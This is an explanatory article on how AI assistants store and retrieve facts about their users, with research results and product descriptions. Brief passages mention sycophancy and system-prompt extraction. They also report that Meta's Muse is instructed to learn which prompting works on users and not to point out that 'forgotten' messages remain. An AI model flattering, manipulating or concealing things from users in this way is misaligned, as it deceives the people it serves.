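# Retrieved user context in AI assistants: when it helps, when it is ignored, and how to test whether it changes the answer

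## What it means to give a model facts about its user

Many AI assistants store facts about their users, such as where they work, which programming language they write in or whether they like short answers. When a user asks something, the assistant's software adds some of those facts to the language model's input so that the answer suits that user better than one meant for a stranger. ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, keeps such facts between conversations and updates them over time, as Gangwar reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (2026).

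User context means stored facts, preferences and background about the person asking. An assistant's memory store is the collection of this information that it keeps between conversations. Some assistants also keep a profile, a standing summary of the user that goes into every prompt without a search.

### Prompts, context windows and parametric knowledge

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which is called the prompt. In an assistant, the user's latest question is often a small part of the prompt, which also includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents or search results, and any user context. The context window is the amount of text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The newest models from Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant,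 have room for a million tokens, according to *Context windows*, a page in the company's developer documentation. The page compares the window to a "working memory" and counts the model's own reply towards the limit.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can say without any retrieved text. Training sets the values of a very large number of parameters, and those values hold what Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, calls a lossy compression of the training data. This is how a model can name the capital of Thailand or list the ingredients of pad thai. After training, nothing a user types during ordinary use changes these values.

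The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a function, f(p) → a, where p is the prompt and a is the answer. Any history has to be in p. Even within a single conversation, the model has the earlier messages only because software resends them with each new one. A new conversation starts without them, so the model has no information about a returning user unless the product adds text about that person to the prompt. Injection means placing user context in the prompt, whether it was selected by a search or supplied by a standing profile.

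The model's parameters stay frozen, but the product around the model may hold logs, profiles and documents, and its software draws on them for each prompt. Lin describes two popular beliefs that miss this, one that the assistant is an ever-growing diary that learns from every chat, and the other that it is "stateless" and retains nothing. Lin suggests asking where a given product stores information and how it reuses it. Companies can also train later models on old chats, but that changes a future model and does little for the person asking a question today.

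### Retrieval-augmented generation

Many of the techniques for injection come from a method for looking things up in documents. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They developed it because knowledge stored in a model's parameters is hard to update and inspect, and because a model may invent facts it lacks. They paired a text-writing model with a searchable copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million 100-word passages. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) now means, more broadly, fetching text from a store and placing it in the model's prompt before the model answers.

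In the 2020 system, one neural network turned every passage into a long list of numbers, and a second turned the question into a list of the same length. The system scored each passage by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, so that passages close in meaning to the question tended to score highest. It kept the best five or ten, joined each one to the question, and passed the result to a language model with 400 million parameters. One version then averaged over the passages:

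p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, z is a retrieved passage, y is a possible answer, and the sum runs over the passages the system kept. An answer gets a high probability when passages that match the question well also make that answer likely. Most current systems skip the averaging and put all the selected passages into one prompt. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) distinguishes RAG in the narrow sense, where the language model only writes from the material it receives, from "agentic" RAG, where the model selects what to look up.

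On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the 2020 system answered 44.5% correctly. The best result for an 11-billion-parameter model using only the knowledge stored in its parameters was 36.6%. A smaller experiment shows more clearly what the retrieved text does. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each post. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with a 2018 copy, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% for one pairing and 4% for the other. The model was the same throughout, so the difference came from the text in its prompt.

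### When the store describes a person

An assistant can search a memory store in the same way, but user context lacks most of what made the world-leader questions easy. Each of those questions named the office it was about, had only one right answer, and could be answered from a public page.

Training data does not contain facts about private people. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, asked four models 1,000 questions such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" without showing them the user's past conversations, and every model scored below 3%. The users were invented, so no model could have met them in training, but the result would probably be similar for almost anyone who is not a public figure. Parametric knowledge cannot replace the missing fact, but it can supply the rest of the answer, which makes the omission hard to spot. For example, a model with no information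 about the user will still recommend a restaurant fluently.

Users also rarely put the relevant fact in the question. Feng and colleagues point out that most people use chatbots as tools, to fix an email or debug some code, and reveal their preferences only in passing, which makes those preferences harder to retrieve. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) describes a lactose-intolerant user who asks for "an indulgent dessert". When the stored context included a plain statement that the user avoided dairy, every method compared chose the one dairy-free option. When it included only an earlier remark that a salad suited the user's "dietary needs", the methods that search by matching text found no match and chose a dessert containing dairy. This single example doesn't show how often such failures happen.

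Some questions have no single correct answer. *The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) gives the example "Should I take this job offer?" The right advice may depend on a partner who has just lost a job or a child who is struggling with the thought of a new school, and the model has neither fact unless someone puts it in the prompt. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) uses twenty such choices, including term or whole life insurance, and argues that an assistant should lay out the trade-off and leave the decision to the user. Responses to these questions can't be scored against an answer key, as responses to the world-leader questions were.

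Litvak and Liu gave five models thirty requests for advice on behalf of ten invented people, with and without stored facts about them, and had another language model grade the replies. The stored facts raised every model's usefulness score, but they also raised the share of replies containing made-up information from 1% or less to between 3.7% and 11.7%. Litvak and Liu's explanation is that a model given some details of a person's life is more likely to fill in the missing ones.

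*CLAG* (2026), a memory design for small language models, notes that standard RAG reads from a fixed index and treats each query as a separate event. A memory store, by contrast, grows with every conversation. Some entries go out of date, and others were only ever true of one project or occasion, a distinction that *QUMem* (2026), another memory design, treats as central. For example, the entry "Prefers short answers" may reflect what the user wanted on a single busy afternoon.

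### From an email to a Thai dinner

Feng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a peanut allergy. Suppose a user asks an assistant to polish an email to a colleague about lunch, and the email mentions that the user is allergic to peanuts. Weeks later, in a new conversation, the user asks for a Thai dish to make that evening. The assistant has stored the allergy correctly but still recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

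Before the allergy can change the reply, the assistant has to store it, select it, insert it in the prompt, read it there and weigh it. It then has to apply the fact, or leave it out if it is irrelevant to the question.

The allergy may not even be stored, because the user asked only for better prose and the software has to identify a lasting fact in a draft about lunch. Feng and colleagues tested this with Mem0, an open-source system that extracts short facts from conversations. When asked directly, an assistant using Mem0 could recall 97.7% of the preferences that users had stated outright, but only 30.9% of those that, like the allergy in the email, had come up as a side detail in some other task.

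Weeks later, when the new question arrives, the system selects which stored entries to use. "Thai dish" and "peanut allergy" share no words, so connecting them requires knowing that Thai cooking often uses peanuts. Other entries, such as an old question about visas for Thailand, may seem like better matches. If the allergy is stored in a profile, it goes into the prompt without a search, whatever the user asks.

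Next, the software inserts what it has selected, and the form of that text affects how much the model still has to work out. A line such as "User is allergic to peanuts" needs little interpretation. If the software inserts the old conversation instead, the model has to find one clause in a message about lunch and recognize that it describes the current user, not the colleague it mentions.

Weighing means comparing the allergy with everything else that bears on the reply. Pad thai is probably the best-known Thai dish, so the model's parametric knowledge makes it a likely suggestion, and the memory store may also record that the user loves noodles. An allergy clearly matters more than a taste for noodles. The relative importance of most stored facts is less obvious, and the model has to judge from the question how much each one should count.

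If all this goes well, the model uses the fact and suggests a green curry, or a pad thai without peanuts, with a reminder to check the sauce. If the user had instead asked how to say "good evening" in Thai, the allergy might still have been in the prompt, but it should not have affected the reply.

Feng and colleagues sort the failures more coarsely, into three kinds. In a retrieval failure, the relevant conversation never reaches the prompt. In a comprehension failure, the conversation reaches the prompt, but the model does not extract the preference from it. In an application failure, the prompt states the preference explicitly, but the reply ignores it. All three can lead the assistant to suggest peanuts to a user who is allergic to them, but each needs a different fix. Better search, for example, does not help if the allergy was already in the prompt.

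### Under-use and over-use

The pad thai reply is a case of under-use, in which the reply leaves out a stored fact that should have changed it. Over-use is the opposite error, in which a stored fact shapes a reply it should not have affected. For example, the same user might ask for a short history of peanut farming for a talk and get a page about allergy precautions.

Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study two ways models over-use facts about their users in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. One is leakage between areas of life, as when facts about someone's work affect an answer about their family. The other is sycophancy, where the user's stored beliefs make the model more likely to agree with the user than to answer truthfully.

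A fact about the user can be on topic even when the model shouldn't use it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) frames the task as deciding whether a recalled preference applies and, if it does, how to work it in. Models do this poorly when they write freely. *PairPref* (2026) paired situations in which a preference should guide the answer with situations in which the model should ignore it. Seven of the eight models could tell the two apart in a multiple-choice test, but when they wrote their own answers, all eight applied the preference in both situations in most pairs.

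Over-use can do more than irritate the user. *Remembered as Brief* tested models on value-laden choices. When the stored facts were neutral, models almost never picked an option for the user without explaining the trade-off (0–3% of answers). With a stored preference for short answers, they did so in 3% to 38% of answers, depending on the model. The preference was only about length, but following it left some users without the information they needed to choose.

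An assistant could avoid over-use entirely by inserting no stored facts, and could reduce under-use by bringing up all of them, so a low rate of one error means little unless the other is also measured. A good reply doesn't prove that the model used the fact either. Green curry is a sensible suggestion for anyone, so the model might have made it with no allergy in the prompt. Only comparing replies with and without the fact can show whether the model used it. Lewis and colleagues found the same ambiguity with retrieved documents. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a Natural Questions item, their system still got 11.8% of those items right.

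## How deployed assistants store and insert user context

An assistant's software can add a stored fact about the user, such as a peanut allergy, to the prompt in three ways. It can include a user profile in every prompt, search the memory store each time the user asks something, or give the model a search tool that runs only when the model calls it. A single product can combine all three.

### Three ways into the prompt

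Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a test of how models misuse stored facts, write the standing profile as a formula:

p = [M ‖ q]

Here M is the full set of stored statements about the user, q is the question, and ‖ means joining the two texts. The statements usually go in the system prompt, the opening part of the prompt that holds the developer's instructions. This design needs no search, so it adds little delay, and every fact in the profile reaches the model.

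A drawback of inserting the whole profile into every prompt is that the model has to process it for every question. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's first memory store in February 2024, OpenAI researcher Liam Fedus said it would hold "a couple thousand tokens" (Fortune, 2024). A 2,000-token profile adds 20,000 tokens of processing to a conversation of ten questions, even if none of them concerns the user. Companies can reduce this by reusing the model's earlier processing of unchanged text. Space is less of a problem than it was, since 2,000 tokens fill only 0.2% of a million-token context window. But a profile is still a short summary of what may be years of conversation, and the software has to select what to leave out before the user asks a question.

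When the software searches on every question, it compares the question with the stored entries and inserts only the best matches. The number of tokens added depends on how many entries it inserts and how long they are, so the store can grow without making the prompt longer. Five one-line facts might take 100 tokens, and five passages from old conversations might take several thousand. The search adds a short delay before the model starts. It can also miss the allergy if other entries score higher. If the software always inserts the top five entries, it will do so even when nothing in the store is relevant.

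A search tool gives the model more control. The prompt includes a description of the tool, and the model can either answer directly or write a search request. If it writes a request, the software runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and runs the model again:

f(q) → s, then f(q ‖ s ‖ r) → a

Here s is the search request, r is what the search returned and a is the answer. Chat search in Anthropic's Claude works this way. The tool's description adds only a few tokens when a question needs no personal facts, but a question that does need them takes at least two runs of the model, so the user waits longer. However, the model can search for "food allergies" when the user wrote only "Thai dish", and can try again if the first search finds nothing.

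The added risk is that the model doesn't search. If it searches in 80% of the cases where a stored fact matters, and the search finds the fact in 90% of those, the fact reaches the prompt in only 72% of the cases where it matters. A short profile can help, because a line such as "has dietary restrictions" can lead the model to search for the details.

A prompt that combines the three designs might look like this:

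```
DEVELOPER'S INSTRUCTIONS
Use what you know about the user where it helps with the request.
You can search the user's past conversations with the search tool.
```

PROFILE (the same text for every question)
Works as a physiotherapist. Cooks most evenings.
Prefers short answers.

RETRIEVED FOR THIS QUESTION
Is allergic to peanuts (March 2026).
Asked about visas for Thailand (January 2026).

QUESTION
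What Thai dish could I make this evening?
```

The wording and headings in this example are invented, and real products use their own layouts. The instructions leave a lot to the model. It receives four facts about the user's life and habits and one old question about visas, and it has to infer that the allergy rules out some dishes, that the preference for short answers affects only the reply's length, and that the visa question doesn't matter.

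### ChatGPT from 2024 to 2026

According to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory feature launched in April 2024 as "saved memories", a list of separate facts. ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". It would probably not have saved an allergy mentioned in a draft email about lunch.

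ChatGPT stored the list separately from the conversations it came from, so deleting a chat did not erase the memories created from it, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. An entry stayed until the user deleted it, which made saved memories dependable but meant they could go out of date. The Singapore entry would still describe an upcoming trip after the user had come home. Entries could also contradict one another, according to a statement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026).

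In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads past chats and builds a profile of the user. It could pick up facts that users had mentioned in passing and had not asked ChatGPT to remember. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison described the result as ChatGPT "collecting a dossier on our previous interactions" and applying it to every future chat.

In its help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, OpenAI explains that details from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what is useful to remember, and advises people to use saved memories for anything it should always keep in mind. A peanut allergy, for example, should go in saved memories. OpenAI also acknowledges that the first version of dreaming was never good enough to work without the saved list.

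In June 2026, the rebuilt system replaced the bulleted list with a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. Users can read a summary of this profile, correct it, add to it and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when.

Some users preferred the older list of saved memories. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one person described using saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer", meaning fixed settings that ChatGPT would follow in every conversation. A profile that the software keeps rewriting is less suitable for that. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the list.

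The rewriting is meant to keep memories from going out of date. After a trip to Singapore, for example, the background process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", so the model no longer has to work out from an old entry whether the trip has ended. OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request for takeout that is still open. With the outdated memory, ChatGPT gives the time in Singapore, 5:19 on a Sunday morning, and suggests places there that are open all night, whereas with the updated memory it suggests restaurants near the user's home in California. But if the background process gets a fact wrong, the error can affect many later replies.

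Memory adds tokens to each prompt, and reading through old chats for hundreds of millions of users also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI reports that it cut the compute needed to serve dreaming to free users roughly fivefold, which allowed it to start offering the system to them and to increase memory capacity for paying users. It does not say how much of the saving came from background processing and how much from answering questions. OpenAI also reports that, in its own tests, the new system is better than its predecessors at recall, following preferences and staying current.

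It is less clear what ChatGPT inserts for a particular question. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the possible sources as past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to the page, ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, but looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve the answer. OpenAI does not specify whether the language model makes that judgement, as it would with a search tool, or whether separate software makes it first.

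Stored facts can also affect an answer through web search. When someone is looking for a restaurant, for example, ChatGPT may use their location or diet to write the search query. The fact then affects the search results, and so the reply, even if the reply never mentions it.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a control that lets ChatGPT users see some of the context behind a personalized answer, such as a saved memory or a past chat (Axios, *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, 2026). OpenAI warns that the control may not show every factor that shaped a response, and that the memory summary may also leave out details ChatGPT can use. So finding the allergy among the sources is good evidence that ChatGPT retrieved it, but its absence there doesn't show that it was missing from the prompt.

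Facts are also hard to remove because the same information can be stored in several places. To remove a misdiagnosed allergy from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where the allergy first came up, then check the summary, other chats, files and connected apps. Turning memory off does not delete old chats, and if the user later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from them.

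### Claude, Gemini and the evidence from extracted prompts

Claude and Google's Gemini also carry information from one conversation to the next, Claude through a memory feature and chat search, and Gemini through a feature named personal context. Pulipaka and colleagues report that ChatGPT may extract new facts after each turn of a conversation, while Claude does so at the end of a session. With end-of-session extraction, a fact from an ongoing conversation would not yet be in memory if the user opened another one.

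Pulipaka and colleagues rely partly on extracted system prompts to determine how the facts reach the model. People obtain these by getting an assistant to repeat the hidden text at the start of its prompt. Based on these prompts, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini appear to use the standing-profile design, usually adding a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation.

This evidence is limited because a model can misquote its own prompt or leave parts out, and the text comes from one account at one moment. The text also doesn't show how the software chose what to insert. The reports that Pulipaka and colleagues cite on this point date from 2025, before OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory. Some products can also look things up during a conversation, so a fixed set of memories doesn't cover all the context they may use. Claude does this with chat search, and OpenAI says ChatGPT does it when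 past context seems likely to help.

Pulipaka and colleagues gave each model between 4 and 16 memories, averaging 10, in a system prompt modelled on extracted system prompts. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years may have far more on record, and OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can reference from past chats. The tests are a good match for a short standing profile. They are weaker evidence about a system that has to pick ten facts from thousands, although Pulipaka and colleagues also ran a check with memories retrieved for each question.

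### Personal agents: Dots and Muse

In September 2026 OpenAI and Meta each released a personal agent, an assistant that keeps working between conversations and can act in the user's other apps. These agents can draw user context from email, calendars and messages as well as chats.

OpenAI's agents, named Dots, each have their own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). A new Dot has access to almost nothing. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that it asked for permission to use more tools when a task required them. What a Dot can learn about its user therefore depends on what that person has asked it to do. A Dot with access to email might find the user's peanut allergy in an old message to a restaurant, while one that has only worked on spreadsheets would have no way to discover it.

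A user can currently have only one Dot, and all their exchanges with it go into a single thread. Voorhees found that the thread quickly became long and that ChatGPT's search did not cover it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state that a Dot has the same memory whether users text it or use the app. They do not describe how the software selects from that memory, or what it does when the thread grows too long for the context window.

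More is known about how Meta's Muse collects facts, because Meta lets users open Muse's files and instructions. Booth (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You*, examined these instructions for TIME. Every hour, Muse updates its pages on the user and on the people who appear in the user's chats, messages and emails. The pages cover how people met, what interests they share and what they have argued about. Every night, Muse analyses the day's conversations. It is also instructed to infer goals that the user has "not said out loud" and to learn which kinds of prompting work best on them. One example in the instructions reads: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

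A Meta spokesperson did not dispute these findings. The files are also better evidence than an extracted prompt, because they contain the instructions themselves and not a model's repetition of them. They show in detail what Muse records, but Booth's report has less detail on which of those pages Muse reads before answering a particular question.

Users can usually check saved memories more easily than goals an assistant has inferred. A user who asked ChatGPT to remember an allergy can recognize the entry and judge whether it is still true, but users may not think to look for a goal they never stated. Meta told Booth that people can tell Muse to forget specific things. However, the original message may stay in the chat, and Muse is instructed not to point this out.

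### What companies tell the model to do with the facts

Once facts are in the prompt, the model needs some guidance on when to use them. Muse's instructions encourage it to use them often, telling it to "strengthen your relationship" with the user by adapting how it talks and by noticing "inside jokes, memorable phrasing, and shared context that makes the relationship feel continuous". Booth also quotes the lines "You are not a chatbot" and "You are becoming someone."

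Instructions like these can lead the model to mention a stored fact unrelated to the request. A reference to the user's sister might make a conversation feel more continuous without improving the answer. Booth's report does not include tests of how often this happens, and Muse may have other instructions that limit it.

Users can write custom instructions that tell ChatGPT what it should know and how it should respond. They can also select "Don't mention this again" beside an item in the memory summary. OpenAI says this option reduces future references to the item but doesn't promise to stop them, and the original source stays in place.

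An assistant can also use a fact without mentioning it. If a user asks ChatGPT to stop bringing up their divorce, but the divorce is still in the prompt, ChatGPT might suggest holidays for one person. A user who doesn't want the divorce to affect the suggestions would have to ask ChatGPT not to use it at all, and would have trouble telling from the reply whether it had complied.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* lists three aims for memory: carrying useful context forward, following preferences and constraints, and staying current. Its examples are mostly cases where ChatGPT should use what it has stored. It recommends wildlife parks and quiet restaurants to a user planning a trip to Singapore, and a flash trigger that fits a particular underwater camera to a photographer. The aims also allow for leaving stored facts out, since a preference can be an instruction such as "don't bring up Stan again", but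 by then the user has already noticed the unwanted fact and objected to it.

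## Choosing which facts reach the prompt

A fact outside the standing profile reaches the model only if a search retrieves it, so how the search measures similarity to the question determines whether the peanut allergy can affect an answer about dinner.

### From stored text to a ranked list

The software first has to split what it stores into pieces, or chunks, small enough to search, which it can do by length. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Retrieval* gives a default of 800 tokens per chunk, with 400 tokens shared between neighbours so that a sentence cut off in one chunk is usually whole in the next. In a chunk that size, a mention of peanuts in an email about lunch would be one clause among several hundred words, and the chunk's score would mostly reflect the rest.

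Alternatively, a language model can extract short facts. Mem0 does this, and its language model decides whether each new fact should add, update or delete an entry, or change nothing, according to *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026). "Is allergic to peanuts" is easier to find than the original email, but extraction introduces errors. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) asked people to check facts that a model had extracted from chats. When the annotators were unsure about a fact, the most common reason (53.9% of cases) was overgeneralization, such as recording that a user "is learning French" after a single translation request.

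Next, much as in the 2020 RAG system, an embedding model turns each piece and the question into lists of numbers, or vectors. MiniLM, a small embedding model common in research, produces 384 numbers per text, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large produces 3,072. The software then compares the question's vector with each entry's, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

Here q is the question's vector and m is a stored entry's. The numerator is the same sum of products that the 2020 system used. It is divided by the product of the vectors' lengths so that only their directions affect the score. For the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

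Keyword scoring, usually done with BM25, ranks an entry by the words it shares with the question. Rare words add more to the score than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and long entries are marked down because they contain more words that could match. OpenAI's documentation compares a simpler keyword measure with embedding similarity for the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing shares no words with the question but has a cosine similarity of 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on keywords but has a cosine similarity of only 28%.

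Keyword search is better for names and exact phrases, so many systems run both searches and combine the rankings. Both fail on some questions. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice-based memory assistant, gives the example "What did she say yesterday?", which a system can answer only by looking at who spoke and when.

Finally, the software keeps either the k highest-scoring entries, known as the top k, or every entry above a minimum score. OpenAI's search returns at most 10 results by default, and developers can raise this to 50 or set a minimum score between 0 and 1. A higher minimum removes weak matches but, as OpenAI warns, may also remove useful ones. Without a minimum, the search won't come back empty even when every match is weak because, as *REMORA* puts it, "ranking functions are not designed to return nothing".

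### How the allergy loses to Bangkok

Suppose the user writes "Suggest a Thai dish for tonight" and the store holds six entries. The scores below are invented, but the order is plausible.

| Stored entry | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| Loves Bangkok and wants to go back | 0.56 |
| Asked about visas for Thailand | 0.47 |
| Cooks most evenings | 0.41 |
| Enjoys noodles | 0.38 |
| Is allergic to peanuts | 0.29 |
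| Works as a physiotherapist | 0.07 |

If the software keeps the top three entries, the model receives the ones about Bangkok, the visas and the cooking, but not the one about the peanut allergy. It may well suggest pad thai "like the one you had in Bangkok", since nothing in its prompt shows that the user should avoid peanuts. A threshold of 0.40 selects the same three entries, and keyword scoring would also miss the allergy.

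Setting k to five would include the allergy, but it would also retrieve five of the six entries in the store. In a store of 2,000 entries, if just 5% scored higher than the allergy, 100 entries would rank ahead of it, and k would have to be at least 101. Lowering the threshold enough to include the allergy would let in those 100 entries too.

### Relevance and usefulness

The love of Bangkok is relevant in a way that a search can measure, because it concerns the same subject as the question. The allergy is useful because knowing it makes the answer better for this user. The language model has enough information about Thai cooking to connect the allergy to the question, but it receives only the facts that the search has selected.

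*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem with 125 tasks, each pairing a personal fact with a request whose answer the fact should change, such as a tree-nut allergy and a request for macarons, which contain almond flour. The researchers planted the fact in a long series of conversations and made the request after 38 more sessions. When they put the fact directly in the prompt, GPT-5-mini applied it in 84.0% of tasks. When the fact had to be retrieved, the best of six memory systems reached 14.4%, and a plain search reached 16.0%.

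Most of the memory systems could return nearly all of the facts when asked for them directly. But when the request was indirect, the fact reached the prompt in only 0.8% to 12.0% of cases, depending on the system and the embedding model. More facts reached the prompt with text-embedding-3-large than with MiniLM. A system that could plan its searches and repeat them up to fifteen times did no better, applying the fact in 4.8% or 7.2% of tasks.

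Li and colleagues use another example to explain why repeated searching helps so little. A cat owner asks about using lilies as a centrepiece, and many lilies are toxic to cats. Searching for "what could make lilies dangerous for this user" finds nothing, because no stored fact resembles that query. Searching for "does the user keep a cat?" works, but to write that query the model has to guess the danger to cats before it has any evidence that this user has a cat.

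These tasks were selected to be hard for search, and 700 of 1,000 candidates were discarded because the fact resembled the request. The results therefore show how search performs when that resemblance is missing, not how often it fails on ordinary questions. A simple alternative did much better, raising the success rate to 68.8%. It put a text file of at most 200 lines into every prompt, and GPT-5-mini rewrote the file after each session. MemoryOS, one of the six systems, also puts a profile in every prompt, but that profile rarely contained the needed fact.

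Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *LUCid*, found that earlier tests mostly failed to expose the problem. They measured how often the conversation needed to answer a question was closer to that question, by cosine similarity, than a randomly chosen conversation was. This was true 98.7% of the time in PrefEval and 97.8% in LongMemEval, two widely used tests. A memory system can therefore do well on such tests without ever finding a fact that looks unrelated to the question.

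Okite and colleagues' own test includes requests such as "Recommend a good workout routine for me", where the user's age comes up only in a chat about something else. On the 895 hardest questions, a search over whole conversations ranked a needed conversation in its top ten less than 1% of the time. This is close to a worst case, because they deliberately combined the least similar useful conversations with the most similar useless ones.

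Many products add a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the search results. Okite and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini thirty conversations, including the one needed to answer the question. In the hard cases, it ranked that conversation in the top ten only 8% of the time, while a random order would have done so at least a third of the time. Instructions to look beyond surface similarity raised the rate to 12%, and raised another model's rate, Qwen-3.5-27B's, from 13% to 35%. The rerankers had apparently learned to judge relevance in much the same way as the search, which led them to rank the needed conversation low on these questions.

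Choosing facts by similarity also lets in some that should stay out. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* used similarity to sort preferences by how much they should affect a reply, and this method correctly identified only 30% of those the model should ignore. An example from PersistBench, a test by Pulipaka and colleagues, shows how this can happen. A user asks whether chili with peppers and soy chorizo will suit everyone at the next book discussion. Jane's allergy to peppers matters only because another entry lists her as a member of the book club. "Leo is allergic to soy" is irrelevant because Leo is a hiking friend, even though it closely matches the question. Scoring each entry separately can't connect Jane's allergy to her membership.

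Even among systems that rank by similarity, which facts are retrieved depends heavily on the design. *Beyond Recall* (2026) compared the top ten facts that different memory systems retrieved for the same questions. In its controlled comparison, the average overlap between two systems (shared facts divided by distinct facts across both lists) was 0.083, which amounts to one or two shared facts for two lists of ten.

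### Selecting records by their effect on the answer

Developers can train a selector directly on how useful its chosen records are. *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, ACL 2026) describes PURPLE, a selector trained to choose whole sets of records. In the paper's example, a user wants "relaxing movies for Friday night", and a similarity search favours an old record that mentions Friday night, although it shows a taste for suspense. A note about films for young children might be useful by itself but make the suggestions worse when combined with another record.

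PURPLE starts from 20 records that an ordinary similarity search has found. A small neural network reads them together with the question and gives each record a score between 0 and 1. A formula known as the Plackett–Luce model then turns the scores into a probability for every possible ordered set of five:

P(p₁, …, p₅) = ∏ₖ f(pₖ) / (S − Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹤ₖ₎ f(pⱼ))

Here f(pₖ) is the score of the record in position k, and S is the total of all 20 scores. Records are drawn one at a time without replacement, and higher-scoring records are more likely to be drawn. With only three records, scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chance of drawing the first and then the second would be 0.6/1.0 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.45.

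Twenty records allow 1,860,480 ordered sets of five, too many to try. For each training example, PURPLE samples 32 of these sets and inserts each in the prompt of a language model whose parameters stay fixed. It measures how likely that model is to produce a reference answer, such as the headline a journalist wrote. Training makes PURPLE more likely to sample the sets that made the reference answer more likely than the average of the 32, and less likely to sample the others. After training, there is no reference answer, so PURPLE takes the five records with the highest scores.

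Yuan and colleagues tested PURPLE on nine tasks. Three were choosing a citation, tagging a movie and predicting a product rating. The other six were writing headlines, paper titles, paraphrased tweets, abstracts, posts on a topic and product reviews in the user's style. With Llama-3-8B, a small open model, PURPLE tagged 49.6% of movies correctly, compared with 47.2% for similarity search alone. With the larger Llama-3-70B, the scores were closer, at 57.0% and 56.6%. Other methods sometimes did better. On citations with the larger model, GPT-5-nano used as a reranker reached 73.8%, compared with 72.2% for PURPLE. With Llama-3-8B, PURPLE had no clear advantage over similarity search on the three longer writing tasks.

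These gains are modest, but in a blind comparison of 250 paraphrased tweets, people preferred PURPLE's version to a rival reranker's 57.2% of the time. The evidence for considering records together is stronger. When Yuan and colleagues removed the part of the network that does this, citation accuracy with another small model fell from 66.2% to 61.3%.

PURPLE must be trained separately for each task, and it needs reference answers, which a deployed assistant rarely has. It also can't recover a record that the first search missed. For example, if the peanut allergy ranks 101st in that search, it won't be among the 20 candidates.

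Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, apply a similar idea to single messages from old chats. Their score for a message c is

log p(a | q, c) − log p(a | q)

where q is the question and a is the right answer. If adding the message raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 10%, the score is log 5, or about 1.6. A message that changes nothing scores 0, even if it is about the same subject. This gives the threshold a clear meaning, and if no message passes it, the system inserts nothing.

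The right answer is unknown when a real user asks a question, so Qin and colleagues trained a model to predict which messages would have passed. Across four multiple-choice tests, their system averaged 84.9% with one model, compared with 65.6% for the best existing memory system. But they also trained their system to answer the questions, so better selection may not explain the whole gain.

### Selecting by attribute and rewriting the search

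Another approach is to ask a language model which of the user's attributes should affect the reply. Zhang and colleagues compared this approach, BM25 and embedding similarity with human judgement on 3,969 pairs of an attribute and a request. They scored each method by F1, which is high only if the method finds most of the attributes that people consider relevant and selects few others. BM25 scored 0.243, embedding similarity scored 0.384, and the best language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.515.

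The language models' main error was selecting too many attributes. People marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. For example, before further training, the small model Qwen3-4B marked "the user is creative" as relevant to a simple factual question. After training on human judgements, it scored 0.641, higher than any of the larger models. People agree only moderately on what is relevant, so no selector could match all of them.

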